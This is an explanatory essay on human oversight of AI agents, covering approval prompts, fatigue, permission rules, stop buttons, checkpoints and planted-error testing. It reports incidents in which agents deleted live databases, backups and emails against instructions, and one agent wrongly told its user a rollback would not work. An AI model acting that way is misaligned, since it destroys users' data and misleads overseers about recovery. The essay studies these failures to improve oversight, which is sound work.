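Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. That result would also fit with the agents improving. But when Yu and colleagues separated each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, approval of the agents' code followed experience, which makes updates to the agents a less likely cause. However, reviewers who also assign the agents' work may learn to choose tasks the agents do well, in which case the code would improve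 as the reviewers gained experience.

Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved. The typical wait between submission and review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Reviewing finished code is different from answering a prompt that holds up an agent. Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the pull requests.

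### Prompts that people skip or can't understand

In Zhong and colleagues' reports, the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 (including some of the same cases), the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever that script contains.

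People don't file reports when an approval prevents harm, so these cases can't show how often approval fails. User review was the least common of the three causes, with the language model contributing to 168 of the cases and the software around it to 218. But the 31 unclear prompts show that fatigue is only part of the problem, because even a well-rested, attentive operator who reads "python3 setup.py" doesn't know what it will do.

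Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeats the purpose of using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These answers are self-reported and probably make respondents look more careful than they are.

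Most respondents (76.6%) check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all are more willing to let an agent read than to let it change things, but 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights. Deadlines can override this caution, as with one interviewee who had three hours to deliver and described reading nothing.

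Concentrating on requests that look risky is sensible as long as the dangerous ones look risky. Agent 2's request might not look risky, because operators expect proposals to undo recent changes during an outage.

### Can asking more often make things less safe?

If people's attention is limited, each routine prompt may use up some that a dangerous one needs. An operator who has just approved three hundred harmless requests is likely to approve the next one too. Building on earlier work about tired reviewers, Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that, past a certain point, asking a person about more actions can increase the number of dangerous actions that get approved.

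Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. At request number n beyond the capacity, the chance is

r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never below 0.2

The simulation used 125 coding-agent actions that Turan had labelled by hand. Software gave each action a risk score. The simulated reviewer saw the actions that scored above a threshold, and the rest ran without approval. Turan then varied the threshold.

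| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action did worse in every row. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed decline, which nobody has yet measured in people who review agents' actions. Whether it holds in practice depends largely on how fast reviewers tire and how well the software identifies safe actions.

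The same formula can illustrate how much these two things matter. Suppose an operator with a capacity of 25 faces 100 requests in a shift, with the faulty ones spread evenly through it. If the operator reviews all 100, they catch about 56% of the faults. Now suppose software runs the 50 safest-looking requests without asking, and these contain a tenth of the faults. The operator catches 87% of the faults in the other 50, or 78% of all faults. But if the software can't tell safe requests from dangerous ones, the skipped half contains half the faults, and the operator catches only 44%. Skipping half the requests helps only if the skipped half contains less than about 36% of the faults.

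If the operator tires four times more slowly, reviewing everything catches 86% and reviewing only the riskier half catches 87%, so reviewing less still helps, but very little.

Two other questionable assumptions probably exaggerate the danger of asking too much. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, even after a break between requests. The reviewer also tires equally from every kind of request, whereas Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they save their attention for risky ones. However, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Far fewer would in ordinary work, so people would give more of their attention to harmless requests, which strengthens the case for asking less often.

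Turan also questions whether there is a right answer about which actions are risky. Three versions of a language model, instructed to judge as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer, labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic version labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious version labelled 45 safe. But the versions were told to take different views, so their level of agreement is weak evidence of how much engineers on the same team would disagree.

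This shows that adding a prompt doesn't necessarily add protection, but I don't think it settles how many prompts are too many. A team would have to measure that with its own operators.

### Saying what the action will do

One remedy is to make each approval prompt easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests this on requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the full invoice data.

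Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four prompt designs. The two most detailed designs contained the same facts, but one listed the agent's actions in order, while the other stated their combined effect in a sentence just above the buttons.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median time |
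|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's instruction and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the effect stated | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the effect may have helped further. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Stating the effect also seemed to help less when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest prompts.

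The fullest prompt led people to catch about 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests than the short description did, but also to reject about 6 more of every 100 legitimate ones and spend 17 seconds longer on each request. If, as in the earlier router examples, a missed error takes 300 minutes to repair and a wrongly rejected change wastes half an hour, the fullest prompt saves time overall once more than about 2% of proposals are wrong. It would therefore be worthwhile for routing changes, which are wrong 20% of the time in the example, but not for routine edits, which are wrong 1.25% of the time. The extra rejections come from only seven decisions, though, and could be due to chance. People may also catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when these are rare than when they make up half the total.

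Salerno and colleagues would also tell the user whether they can undo the action, and how. For agent 5's detour, the prompt might read: "This sends the city's traffic through one building. One command removes the detour, but that won't restore the building if its batteries run out." This seems clearly better than showing only the command. Salerno and colleagues based their proposal on what practitioners said they consider, and didn't test it.

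### Asking only about risky actions

Another remedy is to ask less often. At the network desk, agents restart probes without asking but ask before acting on live routers. Many commercial agents make this difficult to set up. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the research proposals and the products.

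The type of action is a poor guide to its risk. Deleting a file may do no harm if there is a backup. Reading changes nothing but can expose sensitive information, and 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in Zhong and colleagues' reports involved agents leaking secrets. An interface that lets agents read anything but requires approval for every deletion would ask about many harmless actions and miss some irreversible ones. It would be better to sort actions by what they could damage and whether anyone could repair it, which requires knowing something about the system as well as the name of the command.

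Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files, so the agent can work without asking about each one. It prompts the user before sensitive reads, and the user reviews all the changes together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99% of the time) and interacted with the user less. This result doesn't show how carefully people check a large batch of changes. The design also suits files better than networks, because a live router can't use a new route without sending real traffic along it.

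### Approving a plan

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger decision before the agent starts. The operator can see where the work is heading, and changing a step is easy then. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent that performed six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers varied how much people took part in each stage.

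Taking part could help people repair flawed plans and correct errors during the work, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It didn't help them judge when to trust the results, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. It also took considerable mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

This fits the experience of Magentic-UI users, who found a sensible process reassuring even when the answer was wrong. For the outage, "check power, undo the routing change, test the city" is a good plan that an operator could reasonably approve, but agent 2 could then "check power" by reading agent 1's incomplete note.

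Plan approval works better with a further check before any step that is hard to reverse. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early error may already have ruined the later steps. This preference doesn't show that participants caught more errors.

### Rules written in advance

Users could also write rules in advance for what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with approving every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

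One group of 34 people approved or rejected each action. A second group of 35 first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". A third group of 44 had an automated reviewer, as users of some commercial agents now do.

People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, while people who made rules blocked 39.6%. After adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This is the opposite of what one would expect, because people can make rules calmly and only have to make them once.

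The main reason is that most of the rules only told the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the agent asked, participants usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It's less clear why people with rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while people who were asked about every action approved 40.3%. Part of the gap could be selection, because anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But selection can't explain all of it, since the group with rules also allowed more unrequested actions overall. Yan could not identify the cause. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

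The result is also some evidence against the simplest version of the capacity argument. People with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but made worse decisions by this standard. This doesn't refute the argument, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but it shows that fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. The rules didn't reliably save time either. Participants with rules spent 128.8 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142.1 seconds for those who approved each action, and the difference could be due to chance.

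The experiment is limited evidence, partly because nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Yan judged overreach against the assigned task, but people may have welcomed some of the extra help. Of the 34 people who had to approve each action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, though the result was similar in the original sample.

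The categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the task required, so "ask" was a reasonable choice for spending. "Ask" was harder to justify for private information, because "never" would have blocked only actions that nobody had requested. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would come up during the day, and keeping the decision open probably felt safe.

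Yan suggests showing people how often an "ask" rule will interrupt them, and offering narrower rules based on what they approve, such as allowing messages to one recipient. But Salerno and colleagues point out that people also approve things repeatedly because they are tired or in a hurry. A permanent rule based on those approvals could allow actions the person never considered carefully.

Engineers who know their network could probably write more decisive rules than Yan's participants did. "Ask before any routing change" is easy to write, but at 02:09 it would only put agent 2's request in front of the operator. A "never" rule based on the power check described earlier would block agent 2's change however persuasive the explanation was, though someone would have to keep the rule up to date.

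## Interrupting, taking over and undoing

A rule can only block a mistake that somebody foresaw. Other mistakes become visible, if at all, once an agent is working. Supervision by exception means letting agents act without prior approval and stepping in only when needed.

The main argument for letting an agent work without approval at each step is the time that approval takes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the coding agent asks by default before every file write and command, so a user can't start a large task and walk away. Approval cuts an agent's neglect time, the time it can work unattended, to the length of one step. If a step takes 20 seconds and an approval takes 16, about the median for the shortest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, one operator can keep only about two agents busy. Frequent prompts also cause approval fatigue.

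An agent may do harm before anyone steps in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, argue that what a person can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. Auto mode is a compromise in which software checks each action before it runs for signs of destruction, such as mass deletion. The blogger Simon Willison prefers this to constant approval, but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

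### Six stages of an intervention

To intervene, an operator has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, stop or redirect the agent, repair the damage and hand the work back. The intervention can fail at any of these stages. Suppose the operator approves agent 5's detour at 02:15, and the detour sends traffic through the building that lost power, where the batteries last until 02:30.

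| Stage | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody opens agent 4's trace, so the power alarm goes unread |
| Understand | The operator reads the alarm but assumes that the power came back |
| Decide | The operator weighs the options until the batteries run out |
| Stop or redirect | Agent 5 has changed every router before the instruction reaches it |
| Repair | Removing the detour doesn't restart equipment that has shut down |
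| Hand back | Agent 5 resumes its old plan and puts the detour back |

Wang and colleagues found failures at several of these stages in 695 incidents from two public databases. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved highly autonomous agents. An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed in 42 incidents, and effective repair was impossible or unavailable in 42. The same incident can be included in more than one of these counts. The databases contain publicly reported failures and many concern ordinary chatbots, so the counts don't show how often interventions fail.

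Some actions are too fast for supervision by exception. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token issued for managing internet domains. Nobody can notice, understand and decide that quickly, so only a limit on the agent's access or a check before the action could have prevented the deletion.

### An instruction to hold off

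In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

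Much of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is weaker evidence, because an agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

Lemkin learned of the deletion only after it was complete, so he could not stop it. He also nearly failed to undo it, because the agent told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not work. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered his data, according to the software writer Jack Vanlightly.

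Wang and colleagues argue that a real boundary is one the agent cannot cross, and that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only one of the requests it weighs. Replit's remedies were mostly real boundaries in this sense. The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. An interface should also list the available recovery options, so that the operator doesn't have to ask the agent that caused the damage.

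### How Claude Code's users supervise it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how people divide their effort between approving and interrupting. In it, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. In the study, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

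Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: newcomers check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it actively and step in when needed. This is plausible and is how supervision by exception should work, but other explanations fit the same figures.

The experienced users may differ from new users in more than experience. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted often from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

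Experienced users may also run longer turns, which give them more chances to interrupt. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in each minute, they will interrupt 5% of one-minute turns but about 9% of turns lasting 1 minute 50 seconds, without being any more watchful. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that the product's default settings steer newcomers towards approval.

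Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% users wanted to take the next step themselves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The interruption rate can therefore change with the agent as well as with the user's vigilance.

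The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure the harm that users missed. An interruption rate, like an approval rate, doesn't show whether people stopped the right actions.

Anthropic was also studying a product it sells, and its conclusion that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action suits its business. Its model, Claude, classified the reasons for interruptions and the complexity of tasks, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The conclusion may be right, but figures on how users behave don't show whether that behaviour prevents more harm than approving every action would.

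Figures from the service through which other companies build agents on Claude are less reassuring. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having human involvement, but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

### Coming back after a spell of watching

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. A person who has spent 45 minutes watching an agent, or doing something else, is poorly prepared to take over.

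Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this problem in a navigation task automated with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. After the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended greatly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

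Bainbridge worried mainly about skills that fade over months, but this loss can affect even an expert who still knows how to do the job. One remedy is to leave the operator some real decisions while the agents work. For example, choosing between two detours presented by agent 5 makes the operator think about which buildings each one uses.

### How long it takes to take over

Most research on how long people need to take over concerns drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, people braked within 0.87 seconds of seeing a red stop sign. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown and people took 19.8 seconds on average, so they seem to use some of the time they have.

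Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had practised a takeover, and when the warning included a sound or vibration instead of only an image. They were slower when holding a device or doing another visual task. An operator reading agent 2's trace is also doing a visual task, which is a reason to use sound for the few urgent alerts.

These takeover times end at the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees, so they don't show whether the driver understands what is happening on the road. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) call a response "rush control" if drivers have to make it before they have regained awareness. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) caution that the 129 studies yielded data on how quickly drivers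 took over, not how well, and that individuals may need much longer than the average.

Earlier reviews suggested that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds' warning before taking over, and that ten is probably adequate. Those figures don't suit operators of AI agents, because a driver can look up and see the road, while an operator has to work out from text what several agents have done, which probably takes minutes.

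Liang and colleagues reason about time in a more useful way. They subtract the takeover time from the time available and call the remainder the takeover buffer. If an alert about the batteries arrives at 02:20, the operator has ten minutes. Understanding the problem takes six, which leaves a buffer of four, so the site will shut down if moving the traffic takes five. An alert at 02:15 would leave enough time. However, people may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

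Unlike a moving car, an agent can often wait, so the operator can press pause within seconds and spend the next six minutes reading.

### Pausing and stopping

A pause halts an agent but keeps its plan and notes so it can continue later, while a stop ends the task. Both differ from typing "stop" in the chat, which gives the model more text to interpret.

In February 2026, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. Yue tried repeatedly to stop it remotely but had to go to her computer to end the process, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). By then she had lost more than 200 emails. Çıtak reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) that when the agent condensed its working history to save space, it lost her instruction to wait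 for confirmation.

A dependable stop button therefore has to act on the software that carries out the agent's commands, however the model interprets the request. It should work from every device the operator uses. At the network desk, it could also cancel the agent's login to the routers, so that nothing the agent writes afterwards has any effect.

Stopping an agent may not undo what it has already started. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not have recalled the technicians already on the road.

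Wang and colleagues also found that users often could only let a system run or switch off a whole capability. Operators need options in between, such as withdrawing agent 5's permission to change routers while letting it keep looking for a safer detour.

### Stopping one of several agents

When agents depend on one another, stopping one can leave a change half finished. Suppose the operator approved a joint plan at 02:15. Part of the city is still online through its main route. To undo the 01:40 change, agent 2 has to take that route down for a few minutes while agent 5's detour carries the traffic. At 02:20, with the main route down, the operator discovers that the detour runs through the building that is running on batteries.

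If the operator stops agent 5 and removes its detour, the customers lose their connection at once. If the operator stops agent 2, the main route stays down and the customers go offline when the batteries run out. Pausing both agents has the same result, though it looks like the cautious choice. The operator can safely stop both only after agent 2 has brought the main route back and agent 5 has then moved the customers onto it and removed the detour.

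To offer that sequence, an interface needs a record of which actions belong together. The agents could mark these groups in the plan, along with the points where stopping does no harm. The operator would then have two buttons, one to stop immediately and one to stop at the next safe point, each with a line describing the state the system would be left in. An operator who read "Stop now: main route down, 10 minutes of battery" would know not to press that button. The interface still needs an immediate stop, because an agent that is deleting files shouldn't be allowed to finish.

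### Taking over and handing back

In a live takeover, the operator does part of the work, for example by typing into the browser the agent was using. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with a web agent they could pause, override and resume. On the ten tasks the researchers set, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the person took 1.6. People needed about 24 of the 117 seconds a task lasted.

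People took over to correct errors or to help an agent that was stuck repeating the same steps. They also stepped in when they realized they hadn't stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and when the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu or a CAPTCHA. Some took over to prevent an irreversible mistake.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened. "Takeover" users stepped in late and usually finished the task themselves, "hands-on" users alternated with the agent often, and "collaborative" users made short, early corrections and then returned control. The researchers had set their software to find four groups among only 20 people, so the number of styles is partly their choice. Still, the groups show that designers can't assume a person who takes over will hand the task back.

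The study counts a handback whenever the agent takes at least one more step, so it doesn't show whether the agent took account of what the person had done. At the network desk, if the operator removes the detour by hand and then presses "resume", agent 5 may find the detour missing and restore it. Before it continues, the agent should read the current state of the routers, list what has changed since the takeover and show a revised plan. The operator should also be able to say why they stepped in, because an instruction like "don't use this building" prevents more mistakes than deleting a route does.

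### Checkpoints and undo

A checkpoint is a saved state that the operator can return to. It may cover the agent's memory, the operational system or both. Resuming from a chosen step, as in AGDebugger, mainly restores the agents' memory. If the operator returns agent 5 to its state at 02:15, the agent's notes no longer mention the detour, but the routers still use it, so the agent would be working from incorrect information about the network.

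Restoring the whole network to its state at 02:15 would remove the detour, but it would also undo any repairs agent 6 had made in the other town since then. Replit's rollback worked this way and discarded every later change, including the user's own edits. Small, separate checkpoints for each task avoid this, provided the tasks don't touch the same equipment.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that undo also depends on what the action left intact. In one of their cases, an agent that was clearing a project's cache deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. In another, an agent testing a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. A team therefore has to arrange for undo before the agent acts, and keep backups where the agent can't access them.

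Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, seem to be rare. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible. But if these actions were spread evenly, an agent that takes 30 steps per task would take at least one in about 21% of its tasks. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make it easier to decide where to require approval.

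For network changes, the safest undo needs no operator. A router could return to its old configuration unless someone confirms the new one within five minutes. This protects against a change that cuts off the operator's own access, though it would do harm if the old configuration had become dangerous.

### Questions from the agent

An agent can also interrupt itself. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions as complexity rose. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval (11%).

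When an agent stops to ask a question, the operator doesn't have to notice the problem first. Anthropic sees the pattern of these questions as a sign that the model can recognise its own uncertainty to some degree, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Guo and colleagues describe the same weakness in web agents, and trained models to predict when a user would step in so that the agent could ask at that point. Users rated the resulting agents 36.8% more useful, though this doesn't measure how many errors were caught. A model trained on people's interventions may also learn not to ask about problems that people overlook.

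An agent's questions help only with doubts that its software can detect. *ReUseIt* (2025) describes a system called *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* that asks for feedback when it detects uncertainty about its next decision. At the network desk, agent 2 has no reason to ask about power because its notes contain "power ruled out".

Agent 2 should also ask its question before it takes down the main route. If it asks halfway through, customers stay on the detour until somebody answers. With each question, the agent should state what it will do if nobody answers. For a live router, the default should usually be to leave the working route alone.

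## Testing whether human oversight works

An operator with a clear prompt, a working stop button and a list of the agents' assumptions may still approve agent 2's change. The company's records would then show that a human reviewed the repair, but not that the review could have prevented anything. Oversight is effective only if the person's involvement reduces the risk, which a team can test with errors it already knows about.

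### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk. Causal power means they can change the outcome. Epistemic access means they know enough to see the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control means they can choose a course of action and carry it out. Fitting intentions mean they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

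At 02:09 the operator has causal power over agent 2's change, because it can't run without their approval. They have much less power at 02:20 in the version of the night where stopping either agent would leave customers offline. Sterz and colleagues call a control that only seems to make a difference a "pseudo-option", and give a broken stop button as an example.

The operator falls short mainly on epistemic access, which concerns what the person knows. They could see the power alarm with one click, but they haven't opened agent 4's trace. The condition doesn't require perfect knowledge, and reading that alarm would probably be enough to make them hold the change back.

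An overseer's self-control depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles and has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander. Quiet nights at the network desk carry the same risk. During the outage, the problem is more likely to be exhaustion.

The operator presumably wants to restore the city safely, but also has a reason to approve changes quickly if the company judges the night shift by minutes of downtime. Having to justify decisions can help or harm oversight. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand because they can't explain their doubts well. An interface that requires a written reason for rejecting a change but not for approving it could have the same effect.

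All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much of each is enough for a given job. A team can use the conditions to find where its oversight is weak, but not to measure what share of the agents' errors its operators catch.

### What to measure

The share of errors an operator catches means little without the share of correct actions they block. An operator who rejects 30% of all proposals at random will catch about 30% of the bad ones, but will also block about 30% of the good ones.

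Time to intervene should be measured from when the evidence is available until the danger is over. An operator who notices the battery problem at 02:28 has detected the error, but too late to move the traffic.

Harm averted is the most important measure and the hardest to estimate. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors, of which 30 would each take an hour to repair and 10 would each take ten hours, or 130 hours in total. Two operators each catch 12 errors (30%). One catches 12 small errors and saves 12 hours (9%), while the other catches all 10 large errors and 2 small ones and saves 102 hours (78%). The team should subtract any harm that an automatic check would have prevented without the operator.

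Satisfaction, stated trust and approval counts are much easier to collect, but they can't replace these measures. In the studies described earlier, people did best with the forcing designs they liked least, and a new trace display made people more confident when they missed errors. The rise in approvals by GitHub reviewers had more than one possible cause.

Operators' satisfaction may still matter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, argues that satisfying and motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely. If so, a team has reason to ask operators whether they like the job, as long as it doesn't treat the answers as a measure of their detection rate.

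### Planting errors

A team can plant errors to measure directly whether operators detect them. Engineers prepare faulty proposals with realistic traces, and the interface mixes them with the agents' real proposals. If an operator approves a planted change, the software blocks it before it reaches a router. The team records each decision, the time it took and the operator's reason. The reason matters because an operator can reject a planted change without finding the error, for example only because company rules forbid routing changes at night.

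Suppose the operators catch 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 18% to 45%, but it is enough to rule out that the operators catch most errors.

Waiting for natural errors would take far longer. If 1% of the agents' actions are wrong, a team needs about 4,000 actions to get 40 errors, and someone has to identify those errors independently. The hypothetical desk makes about 200 router changes in several months, so it would need years to reach 4,000.

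Forty errors are too few for most comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, a team would need roughly 90 planted errors with each version of the interface. Scores for individuals are even less reliable. An operator who catches 30% of errors in the long run has about a 17% chance of missing all five planted errors in a test, so rankings based on five errors per person will mostly reflect chance.

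The result also depends on which errors the engineers plant. People who invent errors tend to think of ones they would recognise, such as a mistyped address. Agent 1's error is harder to invent, because everything in its note is true of the alarms it loaded. Suppose the operators catch 11 of 20 planted slips and 1 of 20 planted missing assumptions, a detection rate of 30% in the test. If four in five of the agents' natural errors are missing assumptions, the operators' true detection rate is about 15%.

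A better test would reuse real failures, or run the agents on a copy of the network with one piece of evidence missing, so that the agents themselves write the misleading traces. The team could then compare detection rates for planted errors and for natural errors that came to light later. The comparison would still leave out natural errors that nobody ever found.

Testing may also make operators read more closely if they know about the planted errors. This is good for the network, but the result of a week-long test will be misleading if their attention drops afterward. Planting errors indefinitely, at unpredictable times, avoids this problem because the test conditions become the normal ones.

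The rate of planted errors affects both the length of the test and how operators behave. If one proposal in twenty is planted, the test needs only 800 proposals, but operators meet errors about six times as often as they otherwise would. They may become more alert, or reject more good repairs. A lower rate is more realistic, but the test takes longer. Planted errors also take up operators' attention during real outages, so a team might test oversight of outages in a simulator and plant errors only during quieter shifts.

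If the team tells operators afterwards what they missed, the test also trains them. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who have seen a system's errors in training can become better at spotting them in real use.

### When people and AI decide together

A planted-error test measures what operators catch, but not whether operators and agents together do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines this question across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

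On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

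| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, has little basis for overruling the AI's judgment of a review.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations showed a performance loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). They did better when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain on its own could be due to chance. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

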